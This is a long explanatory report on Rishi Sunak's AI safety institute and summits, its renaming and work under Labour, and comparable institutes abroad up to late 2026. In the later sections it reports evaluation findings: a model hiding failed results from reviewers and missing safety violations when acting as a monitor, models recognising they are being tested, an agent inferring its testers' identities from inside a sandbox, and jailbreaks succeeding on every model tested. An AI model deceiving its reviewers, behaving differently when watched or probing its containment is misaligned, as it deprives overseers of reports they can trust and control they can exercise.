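# What became of Rishi Sunak's AI safety initiatives after Bletchley and the 2024 election

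## What Sunak had set up by July 2024

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, was prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024. In his last fifteen months he took up the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), acting without legislation. He created a state body to test the most advanced AI models and obtained public promises from the companies that build them. In November 2023 he hosted the first international summit on AI risks, held at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site north of London.

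*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This standard rises as the technology improves, so a frontier model of 2023 soon stops being one. The declaration also includes some narrower systems whose abilities could cause harm.

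### Why he wanted the state to test AI

Sunak gave his reasons at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help terrorists. Criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse. In the most extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI and be unable to direct, correct or stop it. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it now and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought leaders had a duty to act anyway, because many of the developers were themselves giving the warning and the harm would be so great.

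At that point only the developers were testing their models for safety, and Sunak said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The developers did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and they were competing to build the best ones fastest. Also, only a government can properly assess a risk to national security, because doing so requires secret information. This last argument is the strongest, because it would hold even if every company were careful and honest.

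Some experts thought Sunak had focused on the wrong harms. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported complaints that speculative catastrophes were drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, argued in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation often does no better than chance, and so doubted the value of dwelling on long-term risks. Another expert, in comments the Science Media Centre collected for journalists, found the speech inconsistent because Sunak would not trust companies to assess their own AI systems, yet seemed content to let them keep doing so. Sunak's answer was that the state would assess some systems too, but he did not say what would happen if one did badly.

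### What Bletchley produced

About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, including ministers, company heads, academics and campaigners. Sunak had invited China despite objections at home. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he claimed four achievements in addition to the new institute: a shared statement of the risks, a scientific report, an agreement on testing, and a series of further summits.

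Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not use the word "extinction". The signatories only "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous abilities, so no state took on a duty that it could later be accused of breaking. The declaration set no deadlines, though the signatories hoped to meet again in 2024.

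A smaller group made the agreement on testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. They planned to invest in testing skills and to share results where that was safe. The companies acknowledged a responsibility to test their own models, but did not promise to hand one over by a given date or to hold back a release if a test went badly.

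Their promise of access appears in the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the hosts' own account of the two days, which says the companies would "support" independent testing of their next models. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) presented this to the public as vetting. The agreement was only a public understanding, worded largely by the British hosts, and a company that abandoned it risked nothing more than embarrassment.

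The institute was more solid. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that Sunak had announced in April 2023 and given £100 million. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists its three jobs as evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Evaluating a system meant systematically assessing what it could do, how it behaved and how well its safeguards held. To study loss of control, for instance, testers would check whether a system could deceive its human operators, replicate without help, or adapt when people tried to intervene.

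Under the same founding paper, the institute was not a regulator, and it would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for a decision to release one. It depended on the companies for access to their models. Its budget was to continue each year at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. The UK Government defined "AI safety" as preventing any kind of harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft or disruption. Both fell within the institute's scope.

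The institute launched with partnerships with the US and Singapore, and Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, stayed on to lead it, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Three months later, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the institute had 23 technical researchers, aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun pre-deployment testing, which examines models before their developers release them.

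Sunak's inspiration for the scientific report was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. The other countries "agreed to support" the work and to nominate experts to advise on it, according to the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Naming an expert was about the most concrete thing most governments were asked to do at Bletchley. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, which presumably made it easier to agree to.

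South Korea and France offered to host the next summits.

### Why there was no law

Sunak never argued that voluntary promises would be enough permanently. At the closing press conference he said that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", LBC reported. But he argued that legislation was slow and that lawmakers first needed to know what they were legislating for. He added that the developers themselves were "constantly surprised" by what AI could do, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*, so testing had to come first to supply the evidence. He had also argued at the Royal Society for a presumption in favour of innovation, as a matter of principle.

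Sunak's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said the government planned no AI bill for the coming session of Parliament, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Labour, then in opposition, promised binding requirements for firms developing powerful AI and said the US and EU had left Sunak behind, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*.

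In February 2024, the Sunak government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) set out the case for a law in some detail. British policy was to let existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, according to how people used it. General-purpose models fit this approach badly because a flaw in one model can cause harm in health care and recruitment at once, and no single regulator's remit covers the whole model. Liability also tends to fall on the firm using an AI tool rather than on those that built it. In the paper's example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that discriminates because the underlying model learned from biased employment data. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, though it is poorly placed to find or fix the fault.

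They therefore proposed that any future duties should fall on the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Thresholds would identify these models by the computing power used to train them and their results on tests of risky abilities. But the government set no date for legislation, and would legislate only if it found existing safeguards inadequate, existing legal powers insufficient and the companies' voluntary measures unreliable. It would also need a targeted remedy that did not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

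One weakness of this plan was that the evidence that voluntary measures were failing would come largely from tests that depended on the goodwill of the companies being tested. A firm that quietly withheld a model would also be withholding part of the case for forcing it to cooperate. Ministers saw some of this danger and conceded that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

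### Seoul

Companies committed to more at the second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, than they had at Bletchley. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-chaired the leaders' session by video link. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the Bletchley companies, Zhipu.ai of China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

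Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the French summit, by then due in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text kept in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, is much more specific than anything from Bletchley. A company must say at what point a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, how it will keep below that point, and what it will do if a model reaches it. If it cannot bring the risk below that point, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

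The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own risk thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate". Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies had signed and that twelve companies had published a policy. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore missed the deadline.

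At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they would develop proposals for shared risk thresholds in time for the French summit, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They were mainly concerned about models that help people without state backing to make or use chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. China took part in the talks but did not sign. A group of governments also agreed at Seoul to link their AI institutes in a network.

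### Verdicts at the time

Most of the published judgements date from the days after Bletchley. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought the gamble had worked. Key guests had confirmed very late, and the summit might have failed. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill (2023) wrote that two weeks before the summit, the final package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. But he called its aims narrow and suspected that British influence might already have peaked, since most of the leading companies were American and Britain had left the European Union, which would have given its rules more weight.

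Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, was warmer. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he contrasted Bletchley with the early internet, whose builders had held no such conversation about security. He thought the alternative to this summit was no summit, but he worried most that the attendees did not agree on what the danger was. Governments, he recalled, had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and neglected the ordinary software flaws that let thieves and spies in every day. Talk of extinction could lead them to repeat that mistake. He also feared that poorer countries would have too little say and the big technology companies too much.

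Rory Bathgate took the opposite view in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. The Declaration was not binding, and each government was continuing with its existing AI policy. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told him that the EU's draft AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the G7's code of conduct all had more substance. Delegates also disagreed about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. A Chinese minister wanted more of them, while others feared misuse. Bathgate took it as a bad sign that Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who chaired one of the sessions, was still pleading for a network of safety institutes after the Declaration was published. Governments agreed to form such a network six months later, which weakened that point, but Bathgate's complaint about regulation still held when Sunak left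 office.

Bloomberg concluded that Washington would not cede much leadership to Britain. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used the summit to announce an American AI safety institute, days after Sunak had promised the world's first. Vice-President Kamala Harris gave her own AI speech elsewhere to get more press attention, and Biden did not attend. AI companies in Britain had attracted $4.4 billion of investment the year before, less than a tenth of the American figure. A British official replied that the US had shared its plans months earlier and that the timing was deliberate. Martin thought Britain's summit had pushed the Americans to act. The dates are consistent with either account, though neither would make Britain the senior partner.

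### What was unfinished

The Conservatives lost the general election of 4 July 2024 to Labour, and Sunak left office the next day. He left these things open:

- Britain had no law on frontier AI. The conditions of February 2024 were still only conditions, and Labour had promised to go further.
- The institute could ask for a model before release but could not demand one.
- The companies' safety frameworks and the governments' shared risk thresholds were both due before the French summit.
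- Bengio's group had published only an interim version of the scientific report.
- Delegates at Bletchley had put off the harder ideas to later summits. One was to presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe. Others were to let governments test models while they are still in training, and to require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

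## The UK institute under Labour

Labour came to power having promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had kept Sunak's institute, renamed it, enlarged its staff and brought it closer to the prime minister. But it had not passed a law to impose those rules, so the institute still depended on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tested.

### A new name

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. In his speech that day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he explained why Labour was keeping the institute. He argued that AI could end a decade of slow growth, but that businesses would use it only if they trusted it, so the state had to understand and reduce the risks. Sunak had argued mainly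 from the size of the danger. Kyle's argument gave a government preoccupied with growth a reason to pay for the same research, though the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon probably has little effect on which accounting software a firm chooses.

He could also point to the institute's results. It had become the largest government team studying AI's capabilities and risks. In 2024 its researchers saw models perform at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and they found ways around the safeguards of every model they tested.

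*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release of the same day, gave priority to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study fraud, child sexual abuse and similar crimes with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not the public could download them, and said Britain would share the results with its allies but not publish them.

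According to the release, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in Munich that its staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not be deciding what counted as discrimination. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, that his department was handling these matters elsewhere. He cited a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and a programme to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. As he described them, neither involved testing frontier models before release. If such a model treated women or ethnic minorities unfairly, the government might well find out only after people had started using it.

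Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. These claims are hard to reconcile with the institute's founding paper of 2023, which put every kind of harm from AI within its scope. Either the institute had never done much about bias, or it was now narrowing its scope.

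### Did Britain turn away from safety?

Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, thought Britain was giving up a great deal by following the new priorities of the United States. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris in November 2025, Rachovitsa praised the institute as the only well-resourced body of its kind and for winning access to the leading companies' models. But Rachovitsa argued that Britain had turned away from safety in 2025. It had joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and had renamed its institute four months before the US renamed its own.

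Rachovitsa also compared the earlier and later wording of the institute's public materials. "Societal impacts" had become "societal resilience", which Rachovitsa found obscure. The later materials dropped "public accountability" and references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to individual welfare. Rachovitsa thought these deletions mattered because governments have adopted fairness and accountability as principles through the OECD and UNESCO, and officials who stop mentioning them may also stop working on them. The US government now wanted to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". But if only demonstrated risks are studied, a real harm can remain speculative indefinitely because nobody investigates it.

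Rachovitsa's argument is sound on bias and discrimination, which ministers had openly dropped. Her wider claim that the institute now deals "only" with security risks depends on what "security" means. Rachovitsa took it to mean protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious people, which is close to its meaning in the founding paper. Kyle used the word more broadly, to include what a model might do to the public even without a malicious user. He said in Munich that the researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". Loss of control was the most extreme danger on Sunak's list in 2023, and stayed within the institute's remit under the new name.

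Rachovitsa also thought the institute's new research agenda left little room for studying AI's influence on people and society. But the British technology trade association techUK (2025) had reported in May that the institute was still investigating whether AI could cause widespread social disruption or manipulate people's opinions. In December 2025, the month after Rachovitsa's article, the institute published studies of political persuasion by chatbots and of people's emotional reliance on them, a subject that a narrow security agency would have had little reason to study.

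The same month, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The institute tests for several such abilities, including self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Parliament's upper house, cautioned that nobody knew how fast these abilities would advance or whether AI systems would use them. Experts still disagreed about whether or when active loss of control would become a significant risk.

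In November 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, went further in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham, who had become Labour prime minister that July, read parts of it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and Liam Byrne, a Labour MP on the committee, published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

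They also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter drew partly on the companies' own figures. Anthropic said that AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares.

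Rachovitsa was right that Britain had abandoned part of the original programme, and the people most likely to suffer are those whom biased AI systems treat badly. But the institute was still working on the kind of safety Sunak cared about most.

### Access to models, and what the tests found

In April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that companies were withholding models from the institute. Access then improved without any change in the law. On the day it renamed the institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic. Most of the agreement concerned public services and scientific research, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would keep working closely with the institute to evaluate AI capabilities. The government later reached an agreement with OpenAI too.

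In 2026 the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Cavanaugh and Singer took this as a sign of the company's trust in the institute, which they called the anchor of Britain's influence on AI governance. They thought the access served national security and economic growth. They also wrote that an industry employing more than 12,500 people to check AI systems had grown up around the institute.

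Cavanaugh and Singer's verdict was favourable, and the Mythos access supports it. But their comparison of the institute's tests to crash-testing a car is too generous. A carmaker cannot sell a new model that fails the safety tests the law requires, whereas Kyle had promised in Munich that the institute's tests would be "not a barrier to market access". Cavanaugh and Singer also doubted whether Britain could count on getting the most advanced AI in future, since a few American and Chinese companies control it.

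The tests have still produced a lot of information. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview continued a trend of improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text, and that it improved significantly on simulated attacks that take many steps. The second result is more worrying, because a real intruder has to complete many steps to get from a first weakness to anything valuable.

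Companies have made their safeguards harder to break, though unevenly. The institute's December 2025 report compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to "jailbreak" one as the other, which meant getting it to answer certain malicious requests it should refuse. The institute's researchers still found weaknesses in every system they tested.

In their letter to Burnham, the directors described a more recent evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reported that the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This is awkward for companies that use AI to check other AI, since one would expect more information to help a reviewer.

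In 85% of runs the model suspected someone was testing it. That makes its good behaviour harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one. The institute had seen something similar in April 2026, when its researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off environment on their own platform. Despite their precautions, the agent inferred the institute's name and the identity of one human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of their research.

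### Staff, money and place in government

The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* by the AI minister, Narayan (2026). The AI Security Institute also funds outside research. It puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, and in March 2025 it opened a £5 million fund for work on problems such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems.

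The much larger sums that ministers quote cover several purposes. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the latest Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the previous Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Only testing frontier AI is clearly the institute's job, and the announcement gave no separate figure for it. Sunak had planned to keep the institute's own budget at the taskforce's level.

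The institute moved closer to the centre of government when Burnham took office in July 2026. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet and a post in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government for the prime minister. Narayan also serves in an enlarged business department that now covers science. In September the Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung's appointment as the institute's vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung had been working as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. At the end of November, however, the institute's website still listed it under the old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

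According to Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Burnham had needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI. But the day after the institute's letter arrived on 29 November, he quoted it to Parliament and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair himself. He credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset".

### The missing law

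Kyle had said that Labour would work to make the companies' safety commitments mandatory, according to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI. The group wants the institute to become an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards on frontier AI. But Labour repeatedly put off its law, and the commitments are still voluntary.

At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

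John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said the minister was overstating the legal position. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but this is unlikely to be a crime, and usually the copyright owners sue. The threat of a lawsuit is also limited. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place there.

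A ban on building such models in Britain would not protect the public from models built abroad. Narayan acknowledged this in his October speech, saying that openly distributed models made it impossible for a country to be "an isolated island". He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but put more weight on expertise. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until it created inspectors in 1833 to enforce them. The history supports his case for the institute, but those inspectors had laws to enforce, which the institute lacks.

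Pressure for a law was growing in Parliament. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to each system's risk and stronger independent oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. Sunak's government had also relied on existing regulators, though it admitted in February 2024 that this approach suited general-purpose models badly.

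Burnham told MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before further national law. Khan objected that principles are not laws. Burnham hopes to secure agreement on the principles through the Manchester Compact, his proposed agreement for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Putting international principles first has some merit, because most frontier developers are foreign and would find one shared set of rules easier to follow than many national ones. But the G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that governments might have to act sooner. The government has set no timetable for an AI bill. It is passing a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water and extends them to data centres. Ministers could use it to add some requirements,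 but Burnham accepted that it did not fully address the wider problems of AI.

The institute therefore cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. It has not publicly asked for such powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's speech, the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hoped to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later feed into formal technical standards. The institute depends on companies giving it access voluntarily, so it has an obvious reason to avoid sounding like a regulator. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, Taylor (2026) described it as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

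This weakness matters more than it did in 2023. Sunak designed the institute mainly to examine finished models shortly before their public release. The institute now warns that some risks arise earlier, while companies are using AI to help develop a model. Outsiders need access to the companies' internal work to judge those risks, and the companies can decide how much access to give. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would accept independent checks. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene.

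## Institutes abroad, their network and the international safety report

By December 2026 at least eight other countries and the European Union had founded or announced a state body similar to the UK institute. Almost all of these bodies share its main weakness, which is that they cannot make a company hand over a model, though the EU's AI Office can. The budgets below are mostly opening or planned figures.

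| Body | Start | Host | Budget or staff | Can it compel companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $10 million a year | No |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff | No |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Yes |
| Singapore | June 2022, new title May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | No |
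| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10–20 billion won a year, at least 30 staff | No |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | No |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, working through universities and firms | About 200 million rupees at first | No |
| France | January 2025 | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Draws on existing state bodies | No |
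| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | No |

### How much they copied

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest traced the institute model to the taskforce that Britain announced in April 2023. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and thought the British process leading up to Bletchley had heavily influenced all three.

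"Copying" is too strong a word for several of these bodies. The US announced its institute during the Bletchley summit, when the British one had barely begun, so at most it followed the taskforce. Singapore gave a new title to its two-year-old Digital Trust Centre. Japan said its institute would do no research and development of its own, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to rely on tests others had designed.

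The AI Office, by contrast, came out of the EU's AI Act, which European officials had been designing since 2021, and it regulates the whole AI market as well as evaluating models. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and ask developers to fix faults. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Yet Araujo and colleagues doubted that the EU would be at the forefront of testing without partnering with Britain and the US, because it had less money, talent and access to the leading companies. If they were right, the AI Office would rely on the expertise of the British and American institutes, which, unlike it, had no power to compel developers.

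### What the first wave had in common

The three first-wave institutes were technical bodies inside government, with no regulatory powers and a remit limited to the safety of the most advanced AI. They mainly evaluated models, but also did research, helped write standards and worked with companies and other governments. When Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, only Britain's institute had published significant work on actual evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans but only about a dozen staff.

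The study treated the institutes' lack of regulatory power as partly an advantage, because it kept them small and quick and spared them some political fights. It argued that they still had some leverage, since a company that refused to cooperate voluntarily might face stricter rules later. That argument is now weaker in Britain, where Labour has repeatedly put off its law. Companies kept giving the UK institute access anyway, presumably because they valued its expertise or the reputation they gained from being tested.

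Araujo and colleagues also set out three criticisms that other analysts had made:

- The institutes were so specialised that they might neglect fairness and bias, or innovation and national competitiveness.
- They might duplicate the work of existing bodies, especially those that develop technical standards.
- Their closeness to industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality.

Britain has since dropped bias from the subjects its institute works on, which bears out the complaint. The problem with industry is harder to solve while the institutes depend on companies for access.

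According to the study, a second wave of institutes, starting with France, might give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI, perhaps appealing to developing countries. India's institute fits that description fairly well, since its founders wanted research based on Indian data and suited to the country's many languages and cultures. But the US institute, which was part of the first wave, turned most sharply towards innovation.

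### The network and its joint tests

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes, though several did not have one yet. Australia did not announce its own until eighteen months later. Kenya, the network's only African member, joined without giving any details of an institute.

The US departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members agreed to work together on research, testing methods and guidance, and to include countries at different stages of development. American, British and Singaporean experts had already run a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They tested its general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented things not in a text it had been given. They ran the trial to learn how institutes in different countries could test the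 same model together.

Singapore led the next exercise, which the network completed in February 2025. The participants tested whether models' safeguards hold up outside English. They gave two free-to-download models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model both judged the answers.

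The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the AI judge's reliability when compared with the human reviewers. The participants concluded that translations had to suit the local culture and that reviewers needed clearer instructions. The work was useful, and an English-speaking institute would struggle to do it alone. It improved testing methods but gave no government a new right to test models, and no company had to grant access to an unreleased model because the two tested were already public.

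In July 2025 the network turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Singapore led tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, and Britain led the tests on cybersecurity. Participants were again more interested in how to run such tests than in the models' scores. Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea took part in both the language and the agent exercises. The US, which had hosted the network's first meeting, did not take part in either.

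In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" and "institutes" from the group's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American bodies had already removed "safety" from their own names, and measurement was presumably easier for the US government to support.

The US had not left the network, and NIST later publicised the network's list of key practices and open questions in evaluating AI. NIST also lists a joint exercise in 2026 by the UK institute and its American counterpart, under their new names. The two had tested a model together before its release when both were still called safety institutes. Their partnership seems to have survived the change of government in Washington better than American interest in the network did.

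### The American institute's new names

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, and said they would no longer limit innovators (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025).

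Much of the work carried on. CAISI stayed within NIST and kept voluntary testing agreements with developers. It would look for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyber-attacks and with biological or chemical weapons, which had also been among Sunak's main worries. But national rivalry was now a large part of its orders. It was to compare American systems with those of "adversary" countries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and track international competition in AI. It was also to help secure American dominance of international AI standards and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which could include rules written by its partners in the international AI safety network it had helped to found.

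Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported a statement that called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

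The second view has held up well on testing. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, says that leading companies were still asking the centre to help evaluate their most capable models before release. Trump's AI Action Plan had given it seventeen tasks. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre's new 2026 agreements with those companies cover testing before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. Carvao was more accurate about the centre's purpose, at least in its dealings with other countries.

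The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order applies to all executive departments and agencies, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By 12 October, very probably because of the order, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre's publications now use the new name, as in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The wording is confusing because the centre works on existing AI, not on superintelligence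 in the usual sense.

Who directs the centre probably matters more than its name. Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that in about April 2026 Lutnick had invited the White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. Three of its senior staff were to move to the White House and report to them. In November two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

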